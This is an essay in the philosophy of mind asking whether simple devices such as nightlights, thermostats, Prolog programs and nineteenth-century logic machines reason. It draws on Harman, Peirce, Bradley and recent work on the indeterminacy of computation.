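# Can simple logic circuits and state machines reason?

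## The dispute and the devices it turns on

Reasoning is drawing conclusions from premises. Philosophers of mind have long disagreed about whether a simple machine can do it, and much of the disagreement is about how strictly to define the word. On a broad definition, any device that turns inputs into outputs by a logical rule reasons, if only a little. A strict definition adds a further condition, and philosophers have proposed quite a few.

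The dispute arises even over a nightlight that turns on when the room gets dark. One person says the nightlight does a simple piece of reasoning, from "if it is dark, turn on" and "it is dark" to "turn on". Another says it is just a switch. They can disagree about this while agreeing on exactly how the nightlight is wired, so taking it apart would not settle the dispute.

Computer scientists often talk as the first person does. In *Reasoning about Large Language Models*, a talk to an AI seminar at Cornell, Van den Broeck (2025) called the methods of older, logic-based AI "deductive reasoning algorithms". The blogger Philochristos, who learned about AND and OR gates in a first engineering class, grants that they work rather like deductive logic. But Philochristos argues that a computer built from them behaves "mechanistically and blindly", while a person who reasons sees that the conclusion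 follows.

### Four devices

The nightlight's sensor outputs 1 when light falls on it and 0 when none does. A NOT gate between the sensor and the lamp outputs the opposite of its input, so in the dark it turns the sensor's 0 into a 1, which switches on the lamp. In general, a logic gate is a device with two-valued inputs that determine a single two-valued output. The entry *logic gate* in nLab, an online reference work, describes a gate mathematically as a function on truth values, and a logic circuit as a composition of several gates.

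A motion nightlight uses two gates to turn on its lamp only when the room is dark and something moves. As before, a NOT gate produces the "dark" signal. An AND gate takes this signal and one from a motion sensor, and outputs 1 only when both are 1.

| Dark? | Movement? | Lamp |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | off |
| no | yes | off |
| yes | no | off |
| yes | yes | on |

Those four rows are the device's input-output mapping, a complete list of which output it gives for each input. The mapping doesn't specify how the device produces those outputs, so a chip, a pair of relays, or a person in the hall working the switch by hand can all fit it.

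Both nightlights are circuits without memory: the output at any moment depends on the inputs at that moment and on nothing earlier. (Motion lights in the shops usually stay lit for a while after the movement stops. That takes a timer, which is a kind of memory, and the plain version has none.)

A thermostat needs memory to avoid switching the heater on and off continually. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees. If the heater came on at anything below 20 and went off at anything above, it would keep switching whenever the room hovered around 20, a fault engineers call chattering. A margin of, say, one degree either side prevents this. The heater comes on below 19, goes off above 21, and in between stays as it was. This requires some part of the device to be in a different state depending on whether the heater was on. Lee and Seshia (2017) use nearly the same example, with a margin of two degrees,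 in the chapter on state machines in *Introduction to Embedded Systems*, a textbook on the computers inside machines.

A state, as Lee and Seshia define it, encodes everything about the past that affects how the system reacts to present or future inputs. A state machine is a device with finitely many states. To specify one, an engineer writes down the states, the possible inputs, the state in which the machine starts, and a transition rule that gives the next state for every pairing of a present state with an input. Lee and Seshia also list the possible outputs, and their version of the transition rule, the update function, fixes the output along with the next state:

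(next state, output) = update(present state, input)

The thermostat has two states, heating and idle, and starts in idle. Its input is one of only three temperature ranges, so its update function is short enough to write out in full.

| Present state | Temperature | Next state | Signal to the heater |
|---|---|---|---|
| idle | below 19 | heating | switch on |
| idle | 19 to 21 | idle | none |
| idle | above 21 | idle | none |
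| heating | below 19 | heating | none |
| heating | 19 to 21 | heating | none |
| heating | above 21 | idle | switch off |

Each pairing of state and range has exactly one row, so there is always exactly one next step. If the readings are 20, 18, 20, 22 and 20, the heater is off at the first 20, comes on at 18, stays on at the second 20, goes off at 22 and stays off at the last 20. The heater can be on or off at the same reading, depending on what came before, so an input-output mapping for a thermostat has to pair outputs with whole sequences of readings. Without the margin, the thermostat would not need a second state. It would respond only to the current reading, turning the heater on in the cold as a nightlight turns on in the dark.

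The last device is a program in Prolog, a programming language whose programs consist of facts and conditional rules. A programmer can store the rule `lamp_on :- dark` (the lamp is on if it is dark) and the fact `dark`, then type the query `lamp_on`. Prolog searches for a proof of the query from the stored rule and fact, finds one, and returns yes.

### Implication and inference

The philosopher Gilbert Harman insisted for several decades on distinguishing implication from inference, a distinction this dispute badly needs. Implication is a relation between sentences. Some sentences imply another when their truth guarantees its truth, whether or not anybody notices. Inference is the process by which a thinker arrives at a conclusion from premises, and reasoning consists of one or more inferences.

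Logic books blur the distinction between implication and inference when they call modus ponens, the pattern that leads from "p" and "if p then q" to "q", a rule of inference. Harman (2011) argues in *Notes on Practical Reasoning* that the rule, properly stated, is only that a conditional and its antecedent together imply the consequent, and that nothing follows from this about what anyone must or may believe.

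Implication and inference differ when a conclusion is unwelcome. Someone who believes p, and believes that if p then q, may notice that q is absurd. It is then sensible to give up one of the two beliefs, so Harman (1984), in *Logic and Reasoning*, describes reasoning as a procedure for changing one's view, by removing beliefs as well as adding them. He also distinguishes implication from inference because a person's beliefs imply endless trivialities (that 10,001 + 1 = 10,002, that 10,002 + 1 = 10,003), and it would be irrational to fill a finite memory with them. Confidence can also fall over valid steps. Two claims together imply that both are true, but someone who is 90% sure of each should be only 81% sure of both if the claims are independent.

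If a sock covers a nightlight's sensor at noon, the lamp comes on. "If dark, then on; it is dark; so on" still describes what happened, and the pattern is still valid. A person in the same sunny room would drop the premise that it is dark, but the nightlight cannot, because it contains nothing that could be revised. So the wiring matches an implication, but whether any inference takes place there is a separate question.

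Harman chooses to use the word "reasoning" for something people do, but he gives no argument that machines can't reason. He also admits that perception may involve unconscious computation, which he finds hard to distinguish from unconscious reasoning. If nobody can draw that distinction in people, it is not much help in showing that the nightlight doesn't reason.

The philosopher Koji Tanaka calls Harman's position the orthodox one among philosophers and logicians, but argues against it, starting from logics in which a contradiction does not imply everything. Even those who think the nightlight reasons need some version of the distinction between implication and reasoning, because if implication were enough for reasoning, a syllogism printed in a book would be reasoning.

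### The broad argument and the reply to it

Someone who thinks the nightlight reasons can put the case in three lines:

1. Reasoning is passing from inputs to a conclusion by a logical rule.
2. The nightlight, the motion nightlight, the thermostat and the Prolog program pass from inputs to a conclusion by a logical rule.
3. Therefore they reason.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects line 3 must also reject line 1 or line 2. A critic could reject line 1 by arguing that reasoning requires more than the condition given there. They could also reject line 2 by arguing that a lit lamp is an event, not a conclusion, or that current flows through a gate because of the laws of physics and logic plays no part.

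The closest published model concerns a pocket calculator. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) reprints an exchange from a 1991 philosophy conference. Larry Hauser argues that calculating is thinking and that his calculator, Cal, calculates, so Cal thinks. He expects opponents to reply that Cal does not really calculate because it lacks consciousness or some other mark of a mind. He tests any such criterion by applying it to people as well. If it implies that people do not think, or that nobody could ever tell whether they do, he considers it a bad criterion. He believes that consciousness fails this test, since nobody can check for it in anyone else.

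William Rapaport answers that "thinking" has a range of meanings, from having at least one mental ability to having all or most of them. He considers Hauser's argument sound but "unexciting" under the weakest meaning, and says it is false that calculating is thinking under the strongest.

I would be a mistake to suppose that the nightlight can simply borrow Cal's defence.

 

People already count adding as a mental act when a child does it, so Hauser can take his first premise from ordinary usage. Nobody counts a lamp's coming on as a mental act to begin with, so line 1 of the broad argument has to rest on a definition alone, and the strength of the argument depends on that definition.

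Definitions of about the right breadth are easy to find. *The rise of reasoning machines*, an article in the AI newsletter Interconnects, uses Ross Taylor's definition of reasoning as "the process of drawing conclusions by generating inferences from observations". The nightlight fits if a sensor's signal is an observation and flipping the signal is an inference. The two people in front of the nightlight disagree about the second condition.

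The strict side objects to the definition itself. A definition should tell things apart, but if line 1 is read broadly enough to include the nightlight, it also includes the mousetrap (if pressed, then snap), the toilet cistern (if low, then fill) and every wall switch (if up, then on). If all of these reason, calling something a reasoner conveys almost nothing about it, and people will need another word to distinguish what a juror does with conflicting testimony from what a cistern does.

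Callahan argues in *Does a Thermostat Think?* that a thermostat's success at regulating a house's temperature does not show that it thinks. Hardly anyone would say that a forklift knows how to lift because it lifts more than a person can, or that a four-ton forklift has deeper thoughts about lifting than a one-ton forklift. Callahan leaves open the possibility that thermostats do think, which panpsychists, who find mind throughout nature, would accept.

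Breadth alone does not make a definition false. Everything in the house has mass, and mass is still a useful concept in physics. But people can measure and compare amounts of mass, and a defender of the broad definition would need a similar way to say how much more the juror reasons than the cistern does.

### What else reasoning might require

Those who find the broad definition too cheap have proposed a number of additions.

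- The device's states must be representations, states that stand for something and can be wrong about it, and their meaning must not come only from the people who use the device; the AI pioneer John McCarthy thought even a thermostat had beliefs, three of them by John Searle's account in Futility Closet (2024).
- The output must come from the right sort of process, and for Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Natural Language Reasoning, A Survey*, that means combining several pieces of knowledge into a new conclusion, which excludes looking up a stored answer.
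- The process must be governed by rules and also learnable, according to Lawrence and Maasch, in *What is reasoning?*
- There must be a search among possible steps, where a gate has only one step open to it.
- The reasoner must follow a rule, in the sense of being guided by it, and merely behaving in a way that fits the rule is not enough.
- Whoever infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw it for that reason, a requirement that Boghossian (2014) calls the Taking Condition.
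- There must be beliefs for the reasoning to revise, as on Harman's account.
- The reasoner must be conscious, as Philochristos holds; The Pursuit of Liberalism's *Why we should be talking about zombie reasoning* has "zombie" as the word for machine reasoning without experience.
- The reasoner must have a will of its own, so that it does more than its makers tell it to; this is the autonomy objection that Hauser considers.
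- The ability must belong to a mind with enough other abilities connected to it, an objection that Hauser discusses under the name of unity.

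## Whether every machine reasons: Peirce and his critics on logic machines

Charles Sanders Peirce, an American philosopher and one of the founders of modern logic, defended the broad definition well before there were electronic circuits. In *Logical Machines*, Peirce (1887) concluded that "every machine is a reasoning machine", and he counted a chemist's glassware among the machines. The paper was about two keyboard devices that worked out what follows from a set of premises. The English economist and logician William Stanley Jevons designed one, and Peirce's former student Allan Marquand designed the other.

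### How the machines worked

Jevons's method was elimination. He wrote out every combination of properties a thing could have, crossed out the ones that conflicted with the premises, and looked at what was left. According to Barrett and Connell, in *Jevons and the Logic ‘Piano’*, his model was a dog in a story by the Stoic philosopher Chrysippus. The dog comes to a place where three paths part, finds no scent on two of them, and runs down the third without sniffing.

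Peirce gives an example with four letters, each standing for a property. A capital letter means that a thing has the property, and a small letter means that the thing lacks it, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, from ABCD to abcd. The premises are "all D is C" and "all C is B". For example, let D stand for dachshunds, C for canines and B for animals with backbones. "All D is C" rules out the four combinations with D and c, a dachshund that is not a canine, since A and B can each go either way. "All C is B" rules out the four combinations with C and b. No combination is in both groups, because it would need both C and c, so eight are ruled out and eight remain.

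Neither premise mentions A, so the table leaves it out. Each row stands for two combinations, one with A and one with a.

| Combination | Fits "all D is C"? | Fits "all C is B"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BCD | yes | yes | stays |
| BCd | yes | yes | stays |
| BcD | no | yes | goes |
| Bcd | yes | yes | stays |
| bCD | yes | no | goes |
| bCd | yes | no | goes |
| bcD | no | yes | goes |
| bcd | yes | yes | stays |

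In the rows that stay, D occurs only once, and B occurs with it. So all D is B, and dachshunds have backbones.

At first Jevons did this on a slate engraved with the combinations, and then with slips of wood that he could lift out of a rack with a ruler. A clockmaker in Salford built him a machine to do it in 1869. Gardner, in *Logic Machines and Diagrams*, describes it as resembling an upright piano three feet high, with 21 keys and openings that show the sixteen combinations. Jevons wrote premises as equations, so "all D is C" became D = CD, meaning that the D's are the same things as those that are both C and D. To enter it, the operator pressed the keys for D, equals, C, D and full stop, and levers moved the inconsistent combinations out of view. Five more presses entered "all C is B". A key marked "finis" brought all sixteen combinations back.

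Like the thermostat, the logic piano is a state machine. Each new premise acts on the combinations left by the earlier ones, so the machine has to record which ones remain. Each of the sixteen combinations is either showing or hidden, so the face alone has 2^16, or 65,536, possible states, compared with the thermostat's two.

Marquand built a simpler machine in 1881 and another in 1882. He treated "all D is C" as "either not D, or C", so the operator pressed the keys for d and C together and then pulled a cord. On the 1881 model, Baldwin (1901), in *Logical Machine*, explains, a small pointer stood for each combination, and the pointers for the inconsistent ones dropped from horizontal to vertical. The simplicity would have mattered more with more letters. By Baldwin's count, Jevons's design for ten terms would need 10,240 letters on its face and 44 keys, against 124 letters and 22 keys for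 Marquand's. (Jevons did think of building a ten-term machine, and gave up when he worked out that it would cover a whole wall of his library.)

Jevons made large claims for his device. In an 1870 paper, he told the Royal Society that he had reduced logical deduction to "a purely mechanical form" (Dunning, *Logical Piano Lessons*, 2022). He wrote in the same paper that mind seemed able "to create its own rival in the wheels and levers of an insensible machine" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *William Stanley Jevons as polymath*, 2026).

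### Peirce's argument

Peirce thought the secret of these machines was very simple. An argument depends on some relation among the things it is about, and the builder must be able to set up the same relation between parts of the machine. His example is the argument "if A then B; if B then C; therefore, if A then C". If the builder links A to B so that B must happen whenever A does, and links B to C in the same way, then C must happen whenever A does, even though the builder never linked A to C directly.

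Peirce then compares this with other ways of reasoning. In algebra, people adopt rules for their symbols, and these rules serve the same purpose as the machine's links. In unaided thought, a person pictures a situation under certain conditions and observes the result, which Peirce considers "substantially the same thing". The parts of any machine are also related in ways that create further relations nobody expressly intended, so he concludes that every machine reasons. That includes a chemist's still, though it relies on the laws of nature, while a thinker relies on the laws of the mind.

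A nightlight passes this test easily. Its maker connected the sensor to the NOT gate and the NOT gate to the lamp, so covering the sensor with a sock at noon will turn on the lamp, even though the maker never considered that case. The mousetrap and the toilet cistern pass as well. Critics of the broad definition count such cases against it, but Peirce looked for more of them. In a later manuscript he wrote that the logical machines people design for the purpose are the feeblest, and that a fast yacht is a reasoning machine that solves problems in hydrodynamics beyond the mathematics of his day.

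In 1885 the English philosopher Bernard Bosanquet had suggested, more cautiously, that a spectroscope or a very good chronometer may deserve the name "reasoning machine" as much as the devices that logicians build (quoted in Amini, 2008, *Logical Machines*). His examples are better than the yacht, because people read the time from a chronometer's dial, and the dial is wrong if the chronometer runs slow. A yacht has nothing comparable and moves as the wind, the water and its hull make it move. Anyone who wants to use it to solve a problem in hydrodynamics must first state the problem and then take measurements from the yacht.

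Amini asks where Peirce could draw a line between machines that reason and machines that don't, and whether a steam engine works a problem in thermodynamics at every revolution. Amini also recalls the philosopher John Searle's mocking question of whether nails compute how far to travel into a board from the blow of the hammer and the density of the wood. In another passage Amini quotes, Peirce answers that a logical machine differs from other machines only in applying a very simple principle in many complicated ways, while the others apply an obscure principle monotonously. This distinction lets him rank machines, but it doesn't rule out reasoning in any of them, even the hammered nail.

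The weakest step in Peirce's argument is the comparison with unaided thought. Peirce describes a thinker as picturing a situation and observing what results. The machine's linked events correspond to the picture, but nothing in the machine corresponds to the observing. Peirce has shown how to build a physical version of what Harman calls an implication. The link from A to C exists as soon as the other two links do, even if A never happens, just as premises imply a conclusion that nobody draws.

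He could reply that when A does happen and C follows, a process takes place in time, as it does in inference. But that process takes the machine from A to C. The conclusion of Peirce's argument was "if A then C", and a person has to find that by looking at how the machine is put together.

### Bradley's objection

Four years before Peirce's paper, the British philosopher F. H. Bradley asked in *The Principles of Logic* (1883) how much of the reasoning Jevons's machine does itself. He wrote that the machine does work that would otherwise take thinking, and that in that sense Jevons was right to call it a reasoning machine. But Bradley denied that the machine produces a finished conclusion: "What is called 'reading' the conclusion is to some extent making it." He divided the whole process into five steps.

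| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| List every possible combination | the machine |
| Put the premises into the form of combinations | the operator |
| Find the combinations that conflict with the premises | the machine |
| Remove them | the machine |
| Assert that what remains is true | the operator |

Bradley considers asserting what remains essential to reasoning by elimination. After the dachshund problem, the machine's face shows both ABCD and abcd. If these were statements of fact about one thing, they would contradict each other, because nothing both has a backbone and lacks one. So they can only be possibilities. But "All D is B" states a fact. To reach it, Bradley argues, somebody has to reason that a D may be B, that it cannot be anything else, and that it must be one or the other.

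He does not consider that an operator can avoid this problem by reading the whole face as a single statement that everything fits one of the eight combinations. Peirce reads it this way, joining the columns with "or", though he adds in a footnote that there are several other ways to read a machine's face. Read as a single statement, the face contains no contradiction, and the statement is equivalent to the premises, so it follows from them.

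Bradley also can't object that such a long list is too undigested to be a conclusion, because a few pages later in *The Principles of Logic* he denies that any law obliges a reasoner to drop the middle term, here C, and state only the relation between the other two. He calls the belief in such a law a "blind superstition". His remaining objection is that a row of letters on a wooden box is not an assertion.

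Amini thinks that Bradley begs the question. He points to Bradley's concession that the machine "performs mechanically an operation which, if performed ideally, would be an inference". If "ideally" means "in the mind", as Amini takes it to, then Bradley refuses to call the operation an inference only because no mind performs it, which is what he was supposed to prove. Elsewhere in the book, Bradley gives this reading some support by offering as a mark of inference a mental operation in which a result "is seen to follow". But the division into five steps does not depend on the word "ideally", since anyone standing at the machine could check who does what.

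Peirce agrees with Bradley about the facts, although he had no wish to reserve inference for minds and so had every reason to reject Bradley's objection. He writes that neither machine really gives the conclusion of a syllogism. Each lists the remaining combinations and leaves people "to pick out the syllogistic conclusions." Finding "all D is B" among Jevons's columns seemed to him much harder than drawing the conclusion without the machine. Gardner calls the objection serious for the same reason and suspects that Jevons's kind of logic may have no remedy for it.

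But Peirce himself proposed fixing this by giving the machine extra faces that leave out certain letters. On a face without A and C, the eight remaining combinations would reduce to BD, Bd and bd. The missing combination is bD, a D that is not B, so the face would show at a glance that all D is B. A programmer today would have the machine print that conclusion as a sentence.

Builders had been transferring Bradley's steps from the user to the machine one at a time. With the slate, the user had to find the inconsistent combinations and cross them out. In 1881 the logician John Venn designed a device in which each combination was a piece of a diagram held up by a pin. The user still had to find the inconsistent combinations, but pulling a pin made its piece fall. (*Logic Machines*, a chapter in the history *Computing Before Computers*, reports that Venn believed logic machines were useless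 and did not deserve the name "logical".) Jevons's keys and levers also found the inconsistent combinations, and Peirce's extra faces would have done most of the reading.

Assertion is harder to attribute to a machine. A machine that prints "all D is B" has not obviously asserted it, any more than a logic book asserts the syllogisms printed in it. The same difficulty arises with the premises. Peirce says that pressing the keys on Marquand's machine only formulates a statement, and that a cord must be pulled to "actualize" it. He scolds philosophers for forgetting the cord. But the operator pulls the cord, and the machine runs just as well on premises the operator believes to be false.

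So the objection succeeds against Jevons's machine. How far it applies to other machines depends on what asserting is, which Bradley does not explain. If only a mind can assert, Amini's charge applies again. If a device asserts a result by acting on it, Marquand's machine could do so once an engineer connected it to a lamp, and the nightlight already does.

### No initiative and a fixed capacity

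Peirce believed that every machine reasons, but also that every machine has "two inherent impotencies". One is a lack of initiative. A machine cannot find its own problems or choose between possible procedures. His example is a simple proposition about ten straight lines in a plane, which the geometer von Staudt proved from a few premises in 70 or 80 steps. Each step is easy, but the premises can combine in so many ways that Peirce could not see how a machine would find the proof. He did not count this lack of initiative as a defect, since people want a machine to do their business and not its own, and he gave the balloon as an example of a machine with too much initiative.

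The other impotency is that a machine's capacity is fixed. The logic machines could handle only a few letters. Peirce admits that an unaided mind has limits too, but says that a mind with a pencil and plenty of paper can always go further.

Later machines have dealt with much of this. Amini points out that Charles Babbage had already designed a machine, the Analytical Engine, that could carry out any procedure its operator supplied, and that computers now routinely switch between programs. Programs also find proofs much longer than von Staudt's, choosing the steps themselves. Peirce's thinker overcomes limited capacity by using paper as external memory, and a computer can have external memory too. Alan Turing saw no theoretical difficulty in a computer with an unlimited store. It is less clear whether any of this amounts to originality. Turing argued that a universal machine, one able to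 imitate any other, must have originality if any machine does, and Amini replies that this leaves open whether any machine does.

Jevons's method has a lasting limit, which Peirce partly saw. It works for properties, such as being a canine, but not for relations between things. Bradley complained that the machine could not get from "A is to the right of B" and "B is to the right of C" to "A is to the right of C". Peirce expected that somebody could build a machine for relations, but he thought the premises would combine in so many ways that a person would at first have to guide it, as a weaver at a hand-loom chooses among the shuttles.

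With properties, one can always, in principle, list all the combinations and strike some out. For the logic of relations, Alonzo Church later proved that no mechanical procedure can tell, for every statement, whether it is a theorem. Amini reads Peirce's remarks as a premonition of this result. Church's result does not give people an advantage over machines, because a person who follows a procedure has the same limit.

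### Self-criticism

Peirce also gave the opposite answer to whether machines reason, in an undated manuscript titled *Reasoning and Instinct*. He recalls there that people built logical machines "fifteen or twenty years ago", which would date the manuscript to around 1900, counting from Marquand's machine.

Peirce imagines a much better machine, which would produce all the known theorems of arithmetic and then go on to new ones. He thinks that refusing to call it a reasoning machine merely because it is not conscious, or because it does not work as the mind does, would "fritter away wealth". Words like "reasoning" and "morals" are among the most useful instruments people have, he argues, so usefulness alone should decide where they apply. Elsewhere in the manuscript, he rejects the objection that a purely physical process cannot be an inference. What goes on in a brain is physical too, he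 says, so the objection would rule out reasoning altogether.

According to Peirce, the word "reasoning" is useful for distinguishing self-critical thinking from uncritical thinking. Someone who applies a rule of arithmetic without having learned the reason for it usually gets from the premises to the right conclusion. But if the rule does not suit the case, they go "hopelessly astray", because nothing in the method would warn them. A person who is really reasoning approves the method deliberately and remains ready to re-examine it, and to criticise that criticism in turn.

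This excludes the logic machines. A machine that works on a fixed principle might draw every possible conclusion correctly, but the assurance of this has to come from the people who examined it. Peirce concludes that, strictly speaking, it is not a reasoning machine unless its makers designed it to correct any defect it might have.

Jevons's machine does do one thing that resembles criticism. If the operator enters "all A is B" and then "no A is B", every combination containing A disappears, which shows that something is wrong with the premises. But the machine cannot withdraw a premise, so the operator has to. And if one of its levers stuck, it would display a wrong list with no indication of the error.

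The requirement of self-criticism excludes some people as well as the machines. An astrologer may work carefully from a chart to a prediction but refuse to consider any criticism of astrology. Most people would say that he reasons badly, but on Peirce's strict definition he isn't reasoning at all. Peirce could answer that the astrologer is using a rule of thumb, like the pupil who never learned why the arithmetic works. That answer is consistent, but it makes bad reasoning much rarer than people suppose.

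Peirce softens the requirement by allowing "every grade of controlledness", from complete blindness almost to the highest rationality. Each eye has a blind spot, but people don't see a hole there because they in effect conclude from the surrounding parts that they see the whole field. Peirce regards this as something like an inference, but one that people can't control at all. A marble rolled between crossed fingers feels like two marbles, but the illusion goes away with a little practice. A method of proof is more controlled still, since a mathematician can examine and replace it.

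A thermostat that learns is a good test of the requirement. Suppose its owner wants the house at 20 degrees by seven in the morning. On the first day, the thermostat starts the heater 60 minutes ahead. The house needs only 40 minutes to warm up, so it is ready 20 minutes early. The thermostat then shortens the head start by half the error, to 50 minutes. The next day the house is ready 10 minutes early, and the head start drops to 45 minutes, then to 42.5, and so on towards 40, a number nobody programmed into the thermostat.

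The thermostat corrected a defect in its head start, which at first sight is what Peirce asked for, but it did not correct the method that produces the head start. That method, correcting by half of yesterday's error, makes sense only if today will be like yesterday. If cold and mild mornings alternate instead, and the house needs 70 minutes on the cold ones and 30 on the mild ones, the thermostat keeps adjusting to the wrong kind of day. It settles into starting about 43 minutes ahead on cold mornings and about 57 on mild ones, so it misses by about 27 minutes every day. A timer with a fixed head start of 50 minutes would miss by only 20, so the learning makes the thermostat less accurate, and nothing in the thermostat can detect that.

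This thermostat only adjusts a number. An engineer could add a program that tries several correction rules, scores them, and switches to the best. It would soon replace the half-error rule with, say, one that uses the outdoor temperature. That is criticism of a method in a fairly plain sense, although the scoring method is still fixed. The engineer could add another layer to revise the scoring, but the layers have to stop somewhere. Peirce can hardly object to that, because he says the last act of criticism is always open to criticism. He relies on people's lasting disposition to keep criticising, but he does not show that this differs in kind from having more layers.

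Peirce's examples from animal life set a much lower standard. He mentions bees that stop storing large amounts of honey after some generations in a climate without winter, and beavers that gradually build in new styles when they have new materials. In 1857 the palm-swifts of Jamaica lost a favourite tree to the wind, gave up living in palms, and took over the swallows' nests at the Assembly House. He sees in these changes "an element of self-criticism, and therefore of reasoning". But the examples show only that behaviour changed when circumstances did. The bees took generations to change, so perhaps no single bee ever altered its method. The simple learning thermostat changes its behaviour within a week. If the bees deserve some credit for reasoning on this evidence, so does the thermostat. Crediting the bees while holding that the thermostat only adjusts a number would require much more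 evidence about the bees.

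## What makes a circuit's behaviour logical

A gate is hardware that responds to voltages, and it isn't obvious what makes its response an AND, or logical at all. Peirce and Bradley disagreed about how much of the reasoning a logic machine does, but neither doubted that the part it does is logic. The broad argument's claim that the nightlights get from input to output "by a logical rule" rests on the same assumption.

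### One gate, two truth tables

The philosopher Ned Block, in *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, describes a gate whose wires are always at 4 or 7 volts. It outputs 4 volts when both inputs are at 4 volts, and 7 volts otherwise. To treat this behaviour as logic, somebody has to decide which voltage counts as 1.

| Inputs (volts) | Output (volts) | With 4 volts as 1 | With 4 volts as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
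| 4 and 4 | 4 | 1, 1 gives 1 | 0, 0 gives 0 |
| 4 and 7 | 7 | 1, 0 gives 0 | 0, 1 gives 1 |
| 7 and 4 | 7 | 0, 1 gives 0 | 1, 0 gives 1 |
| 7 and 7 | 7 | 0, 0 gives 0 | 1, 1 gives 1 |

The third column is the truth table for AND, and the fourth is the truth table for OR. Both describe the same hardware, and nothing in that hardware makes 4 volts mean true.

Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) report in *The indeterminacy of computation* that the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz gave much the same example in about 1950. They explain that swapping the 0s and 1s throughout a truth table produces the function's dual. AND and OR are duals, and so are exclusive OR (1 when the inputs differ) and equivalence (1 when they match). NOT is its own dual, so the gate in the plain nightlight is a NOT gate whichever voltage counts as 1, as long as both its wires use the same convention.

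The plain nightlight is unusual in computing the same function when the labels are swapped. Of the sixteen possible functions of two inputs, only four are their own duals, and each of those ignores one of its inputs. So any gate that combines two signals becomes a different gate when the labels are swapped. Fresco and colleagues show that self-dual functions become rarer as inputs are added, falling from one in 16 with three inputs to one in 65,536 with five.

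Peirce noticed the swap about sixty years before Slutz. In a footnote, he describes several ways to read the face of Marquand's logic machine. After the operator pulls the cord, some combinations look different from the rest, and a reader can attend to either group. The reader can also take the small letters as affirmative and the capitals as negative, as long as "and" and "or" change places too. Pressing two keys together joins their letters with "or" on one reading and with "and" on another. Peirce did not treat this as a problem for the view that the machine reasons.

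Block's gate can be made into an objection. To draw a conclusion by a rule, a device would have to be using that rule and no other. Whether the gate is using AND or OR depends on which voltage people call 1, so the gate by itself is using neither, and any logical conclusion belongs to the people who chose the labels. If this is right, line 2 of the broad argument is false, at least for the motion nightlight. Stoica (2023), in *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, goes further, concluding that a computer cannot have unambiguous thoughts, "not even about a number", because what we believe it computes is only our convention.

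The two labellings still describe the same behaviour. Suppose that in the motion nightlight, one input voltage is high when it is dark, the other is high when something moves, and the output voltage is high when the lamp is on. If high is 1, the gate is an AND gate, and the lamp is on exactly when it is dark and something moves. If low is 1, it is an OR gate, but a 1 now corresponds to light, stillness or the lamp being off. The lamp is therefore off exactly when it is light or nothing moves, which is equivalent to the first description.

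This would satisfy someone who cares only about implication. It helps less with inference, because a person who reasons from "it is dark and something is moving" to "the lamp should be on" has different thoughts from someone who reasons about when the lamp should be off. The relabelling argument does not make the motion nightlight's behaviour any less logical, but it makes it hard to say which inference the device is supposed to be making.

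It may also be hard to say which operation part of a brain computes. Fresco and colleagues discuss a neurone that helps locusts escape from objects on a collision course with them. On one description, its cell body adds its inputs. On another, the inputs stand for logarithms and the cell body multiplies, because adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product (the base-10 logarithms of 100 and 1,000 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, the logarithm of 100,000). Looking at the cell body alone will not settle whether it adds or multiplies. If this kind of ambiguity shows that gates do not reason, it may show the same of locusts and people. A critic of the nightlight therefore has to explain what removes the ambiguity in people.

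### What might settle which function it is

In *The Indeterminacy of Computation*, Copeland and Shagrir (2026) use the title phrase for cases where a system could be computing any of several functions and no fact settles which. Other philosophers have proposed facts that would settle which function the system computes.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst makes the simplest proposal, which is to drop the labels and identify a gate by its voltages. Fresco and colleagues find the consequences implausible. On his proposal, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would not compute the same function, and neither would two electrical AND gates working at different voltages. But a gate that one engineer uses for AND would compute the same function as a physically similar gate that another uses for OR.

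Gualtiero Piccinini, who thinks that computation depends on a system's mechanism rather than on what its states mean, denies that relabelling raises a real problem. He calls it "a purely observer-dependent maneuver" that changes nothing about how the system works (quoted in Fresco, Artiga and Wolf (2024), *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation*). That is true, and engineers have good reason not to worry about it. But it also supports the critic of the nightlight, because it means that the difference between AND and OR lies in the labels rather than in the gate.

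Curtis-Trudel holds that a system has a single computational identity once the labelling scheme is fixed, but different identities under different schemes. Speed is similarly relative to a frame of reference, and it is still real. This kind of identity may be all that computer science needs. It is an odd result for reasoning, however, because whether a juror is inferring from a conjunction or a disjunction does not seem to depend on an observer's choice of scheme.

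Oron Shagrir thinks instead that what a gate computes depends partly on what its voltages represent. In his example in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, a gate connects two pressure sensors to a robot arm. The gate outputs a high voltage if either input is high and a low voltage if both are low. In one set-up, pressure produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, so the arm moves when there is pressure on either side. In the other, pressure produces a low voltage and a low output moves the arm, so it moves only when there is pressure on both sides. We explain the arm's movement by treating the gate as an OR gate in the first set-up and as an AND gate in the second. In *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, Harbecke and Shagrir (2026) use this indeterminacy in what a device computes to argue that the content of a mental state can matter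 causally even if computation itself is insensitive to content.

Frances Egan, whose book Shagrir was discussing, argues in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that we can fully explain the arm's behaviour by specifying how the gate responds to each voltage and which voltages it receives. In her view, talk of representation is a gloss on that explanation. She seems to be right about the arm. But those facts do not settle whether to describe the arm as moving when either side is pressed or as staying still when neither is. As Shagrir notes, we can extend the relabelling to the whole system, and adding more causes to the explanation will not prevent this.

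Purpose might make a circuit's behaviour logical. Fresco and colleagues develop this proposal for a slightly different ambiguity, which comes from how we group physical states rather than how we name them. They imagine a plankton with two light receptors. It drifts if both are in the dark, swims upward if both are in bright light, and swims sideways in every other case.

- Suppose it is looking for food near the surface. What matters is whether it swims up, so dim light counts with darkness as 0 and sideways counts with drifting as 0. It swims up only if both receptors get bright light, which is AND.
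- Suppose instead that it is getting away from a crowd of competitors. Any swimming will do, so dim light counts with bright light as 1 and sideways counts with upward as 1. It swims if either receptor gets any light, which is OR.

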